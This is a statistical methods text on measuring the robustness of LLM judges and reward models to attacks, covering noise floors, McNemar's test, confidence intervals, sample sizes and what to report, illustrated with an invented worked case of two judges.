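If an attack only erases knowledge, a guesser scores 50% on balanced pairs both before and after it, so the curve relating accuracy before the attack to expected accuracy after it must pass through 50% on both axes. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) derives the same result for a simple two-label problem in which the shift has a random direction unrelated to the classifier. On the probit scale, the accuracies before and after the shift lie close to a line through the origin, so 50% maps to 50%.

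The image classifiers roughly meet this condition. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories has a clean accuracy of 0.1%, and the line from Andreassen and colleagues predicts 0.10% accuracy under the shift. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is 10% accurate, their line predicts 9.1%.

A line fitted only to strong pairwise evaluators can pass far from the chance point. Suppose four reference evaluators have clean accuracies of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and an attack erases 40% of each one's knowledge. Their attacked accuracies are 68%, 71%, 74% and 77%. A straight line on the log-odds scale fits these almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). But at a clean accuracy of 55%, the line gives an expected attacked accuracy of 61%, as if the attack would improve the evaluator. An evaluator that started at 55% and also lost 40% of its knowledge would fall to 53%. Its effective robustness would appear to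 be −8 points, although it was as vulnerable as the others.

With the correct curve, its effective robustness would be zero, but it would have almost no room to do better. An evaluator that starts at 55% and is unaffected by the attack finishes only 2 points above the expected 53%, while one that starts at 95% can finish 18 points above the curve. For evaluators that start near chance, effective robustness therefore has the same limitation as the absolute drop.

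Tests of image classifiers also show the curve changing at the weak end. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit two separate lines. Pairs chosen because one leading judge got them wrong might well produce a similar bend. On a more ordinary test, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fits two joined lines to 66 classifiers, one of them for the weakest six. The two lines fit about as well as a single line on the probit scale, so a good overall fit is weak evidence about the lowest part of the curve.

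Attacks that push evaluators toward the worse response can leave a guesser below 50%, so the curve can pass well below the chance point. These attacks may also fail to produce a usable curve. *Accuracy on the Line* warns that the trend can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. In the appendix to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, attacks tuned to each classifier reduced average accuracy from 76.1% to 21.2% for ResNet-50 and from 56.5% to 24.1% for AlexNet, a much older design.

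Even untuned changes to images can break the trend between clean accuracy and accuracy on the changed images. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Models Out Of Line* (2022), tested classifiers after removing many of their connections. In one group, clean accuracy explained 96% of the variation in accuracy on brightened images but only 16% on images with random noise. A tester should check how well the trend fits for each attack before using the trend as a baseline.

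### How many reference evaluators a study needs

Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 models, and Shi and colleagues used between 103 and 148. Studies of judges and reward models are smaller. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models.

The number of reference evaluators needed depends mostly on how widely ordinary evaluators scatter around the curve. The next table shows how far a new evaluator must be from its expected accuracy to differ significantly at the usual 5% level, assuming a roughly straight relationship and a standard deviation of 3 points around the curve. The "weak" evaluator has a clean accuracy two standard deviations below the reference average.

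| Reference evaluators | New evaluator of average accuracy | Weak new evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 10 | 7 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 6 points | 7 points |
| 80 | 6 points | 6 points |

Around 20 references are enough in this case, because adding more would locate the curve more precisely but would not reduce the scatter around it. The references need to cover the whole range of accuracies, including the weak end. They should also be reasonably independent, since ten reward models built on the same language model might share most of their weaknesses. Even 80 references would not help with the evaluator that starts at 55%, because it can finish at most 2 points above the curve and would need to finish about 6 points above it.

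Developers of reward models can easily create references by training on random subsets of their data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that, for image models on natural shifts, changing only the amount of training data alters accuracy but not effective robustness. Researchers cannot retrain a commercial judge this way. A study of safety judges would also need several reference curves, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges' accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model that produced the outputs.

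### Matching evaluators on clean accuracy

A simpler method is to compare only evaluators with the same clean accuracy. If two evaluators start at 70% and finish at 60% and 64%, every scale ranks them the same way and the tester needs no curve. This is probably the best choice when such evaluators exist.

Evaluators matched on clean accuracy may match partly by luck. Suppose one family of evaluators averages 60% clean accuracy and another averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 4 points within each family. A tester measures them on 200 pairs and chooses one from each family that scored 65%. The first probably scored above its true accuracy and the second below. Their expected true accuracies are about 63% and 67%, so on new pairs we would expect them to differ by about 4 points even without an attack. The tester can avoid mistaking this for a difference in robustness by matching the evaluators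 on one set of pairs and measuring both clean and attacked accuracy on another.

Testers could match the evaluators' accuracies by training the stronger one fully on less data, which would be safer than stopping its training early. The results from Andreassen and colleagues suggest that early stopping could favour the stronger evaluator, since a partly fine-tuned model can be unusually robust for its accuracy.

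### Using only items that both evaluators judge correctly

The tester can also keep both evaluators and use only the items that both judge correctly. A single clean run would let in too many lucky guesses, so the tester should again require several correct runs.

If we keep only the items that the evaluators knowing 90% and 10% of the items both answer correctly in all five clean runs, about 120 of 1,000 remain. On new clean runs of these items, their accuracies are nearly 100% and about 90%. An attack that erases 40% of their knowledge then lowers accuracy by about 20 and 16 points, compared with 18 and 2 on the full set. The choice of scale matters much less on the selected items because the evaluators start from similar accuracies.

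But the items that both evaluators judge correctly are not equally difficult for the two. Andreassen and colleagues found that standard image classifiers largely agree about which images are hard, and that a weaker one is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. If evaluators behave similarly, the shared items are nearly all the items the weak evaluator judges correctly. Most will be easy for the strong evaluator, which will judge them by wide margins that an attack is less likely to overturn. The comparison leaves out the items that only the strong evaluator judges correctly, where it is most likely to be vulnerable, so the tester should report the strong evaluator's results on those items separately.

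The shared set also changes with each pair of evaluators. A strong evaluator may lose 5 points on the items it shares with one evaluator and 12 on those it shares with another, so a tester cannot combine these pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Ranking three or more evaluators requires one set of items that all of them judge reliably, and the weakest evaluator will largely determine how small and how easy that set is.

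## A complete worked case, with sample sizes and intervals

In this invented case, a tester wants to know how an attack that inserts irrelevant text into both responses affects two language-model judges, A and B. Each judge evaluates the same 400 balanced pairs of responses, so chance accuracy is 50%. Two people labelled the pairs separately and agreed on 82% of them, so even a perfect judge would match only about 90% of the labels.

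| Out of 400 pairs | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 340 | 232 |
| Right under attack | 280 | 216 |
| Right verdicts turned wrong | 76 | 84 |
| Wrong verdicts turned right | 16 | 68 |
| Verdicts changed in a second clean run | 20 | 120 |

### From counts to metrics

| Metric | Judge A | Judge B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 4 points | B |
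| Relative drop | 60/340 = 17.6% | 16/232 = 6.9% | B |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 15/35 = 43% | 4/8 = 50% | A |
| Flip rate, all pairs | 92/400 = 23% | 152/400 = 38% | A |
| Attack success rate | 76/340 = 22.4% | 84/232 = 36.2% | A |
| Attack's own flip rate | 20% | 20% | Neither |

The last row corrects the flip rate for the noise floor, which is 5% for A and 30% for B. The correction gives (0.23 − 0.05)/0.90 for A and (0.38 − 0.30)/0.40 for B.

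The judges would also differ little on confidently correct items. In the know-or-guess model with stable errors, these counts imply that A reliably gets 320 pairs right and 40 wrong, and guesses on the other 40. B reliably gets 112 right and 48 wrong, and guesses on 240. Guessing accounts for 10 of A's 76 right verdicts that turned wrong and 60 of B's 84. The attack therefore overturned 66 of A's 320 reliably correct verdicts and 24 of B's 112, about 21% in both cases.

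To check this, the tester could keep the pairs that each judge gets right in five clean runs, about 321 for A and 120 for B. On those pairs, A's accuracy would fall by about 21 points and B's by about 20 between a fresh clean run and an attacked run.

Subtracting the noise floor can also change the comparison between real judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares language-model judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Every original prompt was sent twice, and the share of verdicts that changed on repetition was subtracted from the raw flip rate. By the raw flip rate, the typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests. After the subtraction, it looked more robust in only three.

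Subtraction alone, which Lukassen and colleagues consider adequate for their mostly consistent judges, would give 18 points for A but only 8 for B.

### McNemar's test and the interval for each drop

Another sample of pairs, or another run on the same pairs, would give slightly different counts, so a drop could be due to chance. The usual check is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. The tester can treat the clean and attacked runs as the two classifiers.

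The test uses only the items on which the two runs disagree. If the attack had no effect on accuracy, a changed verdict would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With b right verdicts turned wrong and g wrong verdicts turned right, the statistic is

(b − g)² / (b + g).

The test statistic is 60²/92 = 39.1 for A and 16²/152 = 1.7 for B. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a result as extreme as A's less than once in a billion tests, but one as extreme as B's about 19% of the time.

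Guessing adds about equally to b and g, so it does not create a false drop. But it increases b + g (most of B's 152 changes are noise), which makes a real drop harder to detect.

Statistical software offers several versions of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five of them across 9,595 scenarios. The exact version was much too cautious, with a false-alarm rate barely above 3% when the target was 5%. The paper recommends either the plain statistic above or the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For B, the plain, mid-p and exact versions give p-values of about 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22, so the choice doesn't change the conclusion here.

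An interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the drop could be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference in score on each item and then the standard error of those differences. Here the difference is 1 for a right verdict turned wrong, −1 for a wrong verdict turned right and 0 otherwise. With N items, the standard error is

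√(b + g − (b − g)²/N) / N.

The standard error is (√83)/400, or 2.3 points, for A and (√151.4)/400, or 3.1 points, for B. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 95% intervals of 15 ± 4.5 points for A's drop and 4 ± 6.0 points for B's. B may have lost as much as 10 points or gained as much as 2.

A reader cannot calculate these intervals from the two accuracies alone. Hirji and Fagerland (2011) make the same point about medical studies in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*. B's fall from 232 to 216 could also have come from 16 right verdicts turning wrong and none turning right. McNemar's statistic would then be 16, and the interval would be 4 ± 1.9 points. If a paper gives both accuracies and the p-value from McNemar's test, a reader can calculate the paired counts from them. For B, a p-value of 0.19 and a net loss of 16 imply about 150 changed verdicts.

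All these intervals would be wider if the 400 pairs came in related groups, such as four pairs for each of 100 prompts. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. In Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the number of questions needed to separate two neighbouring models on a leaderboard rose from 432 to 13,621 after allowing for correlation within subjects. A tester with grouped pairs can calculate the standard error from group totals.

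### Intervals for ratios

The paired bootstrap can produce an interval for almost any metric. The tester draws 400 pairs at random, with replacement, from the original 400, keeping each pair's clean and attacked verdicts together. The tester calculates the metric on this sample, repeats the process 10,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If each pair also keeps both judges' verdicts, the same procedure gives an interval for the difference between the judges' drops.

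The bootstrap works well for absolute drops, and for relative drops when clean accuracy is far from zero. Standard approximations give relative drops of 17.6% ± 5.0 for A and 6.9% ± 10.1 for B. The bootstrap is less reliable for the share of above-chance accuracy lost, because that share is meaningless when a resample's clean accuracy is at or below 50%. With only 100 pairs in B's proportions, this would happen in about 6% of resamples.

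Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends a method that the statistician E. C. Fieller published in 1940. Instead of calculating the ratio directly, it tests every possible value of it. If the true share lost is s, then

drop − s × (clean accuracy − chance)

should be zero apart from sampling error. The interval contains every s for which the result is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

For B, a share of 0% gives 4 points, which is 1.3 standard errors from zero, and a share of 100% gives 4 − 8 = −4 points, which is 1.6 standard errors from zero. The data are therefore consistent with B having lost none of its above-chance accuracy or all of it. The full interval, −44% to 113%, is too wide to be useful. For A, the same method gives an interval of 31% to 55%.

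The interval has no limits when clean accuracy is not significantly different from chance, which for 400 pairs means between about 45% and 55%. With 100 pairs in B's proportions, Fieller's method would not exclude any value.

Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall far short of its stated confidence level, so an infinite interval does not mean the method has failed. The ordinary bootstrap has this flaw. It would give finite limits for a judge that might be guessing, and a reader could easily trust them.

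### How many pairs the test needs

Kotawala gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a drop in a paired test. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (flip rate − drop²) / drop²,

where the flip rate counts all changes between right and wrong. With B's flip rate of 0.38 and a drop of 0.04, the answer is about 1,860 pairs. If the true drop were only 2 points, the test would need about 7,400.

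Before running the attack, the tester should choose the smallest drop that would matter and calculate how many pairs are needed to detect it. Kotawala warns against using power calculated afterwards from the observed drop to argue that a result is true or false. The 1,860 figure shows only that 400 pairs are too few to detect a drop of this size reliably.

By the same formula, the smallest drop that 400 pairs would detect with 80% power is 6.4 points for A and 8.6 points for B. But B is only 8 points above chance, so this test could easily miss an attack that reduced B to guessing.

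A test that is too small also exaggerates the drops it detects. Card and colleagues describe this as a general problem in language research. If B's true drop is 4 points, a result from 400 pairs is significant only when the observed drop is more than about 6 points, so every significant drop would overstate the true drop by at least half.

Repeated runs can partly make up for a shortage of pairs, because averaging a judge's verdicts on each pair reduces the noise from guessing. Miller gives a version of the sample-size formula that allows for this. If B is as noisy under attack as it is without one, five clean runs and five attacked runs would cut the required number of pairs from 1,860 to about 680. The tester would need about 6,800 verdicts instead of 3,720, so repeated runs make sense when labelled pairs cost more than judge calls.

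Miller advises against lowering the judge's temperature to make its verdicts more consistent, unless the tester wants to study the judge at that temperature. A judge with a 45% chance of being right on some pair at its normal temperature may be wrong on that pair every time at temperature zero.

### Which conclusions survive

The attack clearly reduced A's accuracy, by between 10 and 20 points. It probably changed some of B's verdicts too, since B's flip rate exceeded its noise floor by 8 ± 6.5 points, treating the errors in the two rates as independent. The data do not show that B's accuracy fell. If accuracy on B's confidently correct pairs dropped by 20 ± 8 points, as predicted, that would show that the attack can overturn verdicts B normally gets right. On the full set, changes from wrong to right among B's stable errors could still offset some of that loss.

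We can't call either judge more robust. The attack's own flip rate is 20% ± 5 points for A and 20% ± 14 points for B, so B could be considerably more or less vulnerable than A.

None of this uncertainty affects which judge to deploy. Under attack, A is right on 70% of pairs and B on 54%. Even if the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the margin of error on this 16-point difference is only 6.6 points. If an attack affects a share q of the inputs, A's expected accuracy is 85 − 15q and B's is 58 − 4q, in percentage points, so A is more accurate at every attack rate.

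To test a defence, the tester should compare the same judge's accuracy with and without it, on both clean and attacked runs. A smaller drop in accuracy under attack is not enough to show that the defence works, as the paraphrase-trained reward model's results on safety items illustrate. A McNemar test on each set of runs would check whether the difference in accuracy is larger than chance would explain.

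Ranking attacks is simpler if every attack uses the same judge, pairs and clean run. The most damaging attack then leaves the lowest attacked accuracy, and all three drop metrics give the same order. Judge A is better for this because its accuracy can fall 35 points before reaching chance, although the order might be different for B.

With ten attacks, the simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 5% significance level by ten, so each test needs about 70% more pairs.

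### What to report

The table shows what the tester should publish for both judges. The ± figures are 95% margins in percentage points.

| What to report | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and chance level | 400 balanced pairs, 50% | 400 balanced pairs, 50% |
| Ceiling set by the labels | About 90% | About 90% |
| Clean accuracy | 85% ± 3.5 | 58% ± 4.8 |
| Attacked accuracy | 70% ± 4.5 | 54% ± 4.9 |
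| Right in both runs | 264 | 148 |
| Right turned wrong | 76 | 84 |
| Wrong turned right | 16 | 68 |
| Wrong in both runs | 44 | 100 |
| Absolute drop | 15 ± 4.5 points | 4 ± 6.0 points |
| Noise floor, one clean repeat | 5% ± 2.1 | 30% ± 4.5 |
| Attack's own flip rate | 20% ± 5 | 20% ± 14 |
| Rule for confidently correct items | Right in 5 of 5 clean runs, with a fresh baseline run | Same |
| Items kept by that rule | 321 | 120 |
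| Drop on those items | 21 ± 4 points | 20 ± 8 points |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 43% (31% to 55%) | No useful estimate (−44% to 113%) |

Readers can use the four paired counts to recalculate the accuracies, drops and flip rates, and to rerun McNemar's test. The noise floor has to come from a separate run, and Ayyagari recommends publishing an interval for it as well.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) similarly recommends reporting a judge's jitter (random changes of verdict) alongside its flip rate. GPT-5.4-mini had a net flip rate of −2.9% on one of the paper's two datasets. A negative value cannot be the actual share of verdicts that changed, and the paper attributes it to higher jitter on that dataset.

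### Signs that a robustness claim reflects baseline accuracy

It is a warning sign when the least accurate models have the smallest drops. *GENEB* (2026) compares genomic models trained on a full dataset with the same models given very few examples. The five smallest absolute drops, from about 0.20 to 0.28, were all in models among the weakest with full training, while several of the best models lost more than 0.42. The paper explains that the weak models had little room to fall and were not more robust.

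Researchers sometimes recognise a floor effect in one result but overlook it in another. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, tested 29 models on questions about objects in sets of images. Average accuracy on counting questions was 24.3% on easy items, 27.0% on items with small or hidden objects and 29.5% on items with misleading scenes. The researchers think accuracy did not fall on the harder items because the models were already close to guessing.

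But Min and colleagues also conclude that open models with higher baseline accuracy are often more vulnerable, citing drops of 27.2% and 21.8% for two Qwen models. The same floor effect could explain much of that pattern. Those two models still had the highest and third-highest overall accuracy among the open models when easy questions were included.

A robustness measure that divides by clean accuracy can still depend on it. *Robust Onion* (2026) reports that relative robustness, which is 1 minus the relative drop, rises roughly in line with accuracy across object detectors, even though it describes the measure as independent of absolute performance. Guessing probably doesn't explain this, because random answers would score close to zero on this task. The more accurate detectors may really handle noise better, but a new training method would still need to show effective robustness.

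The lack of a significant drop does not prove that a judge is robust. Lukassen and colleagues count a judge as biased only if the lower end of the interval for its extra flips is above 5 points. One decision model, Solar Decide, had the fewest biases by this rule, but it changed about one in ten verdicts when they repeated prompts from one of their two datasets. Seven of its twelve results were unclear because the intervals were so wide. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the noise may hide biases, and that a judge that changes its verdicts at random is a poor judge whether or not it is biased.
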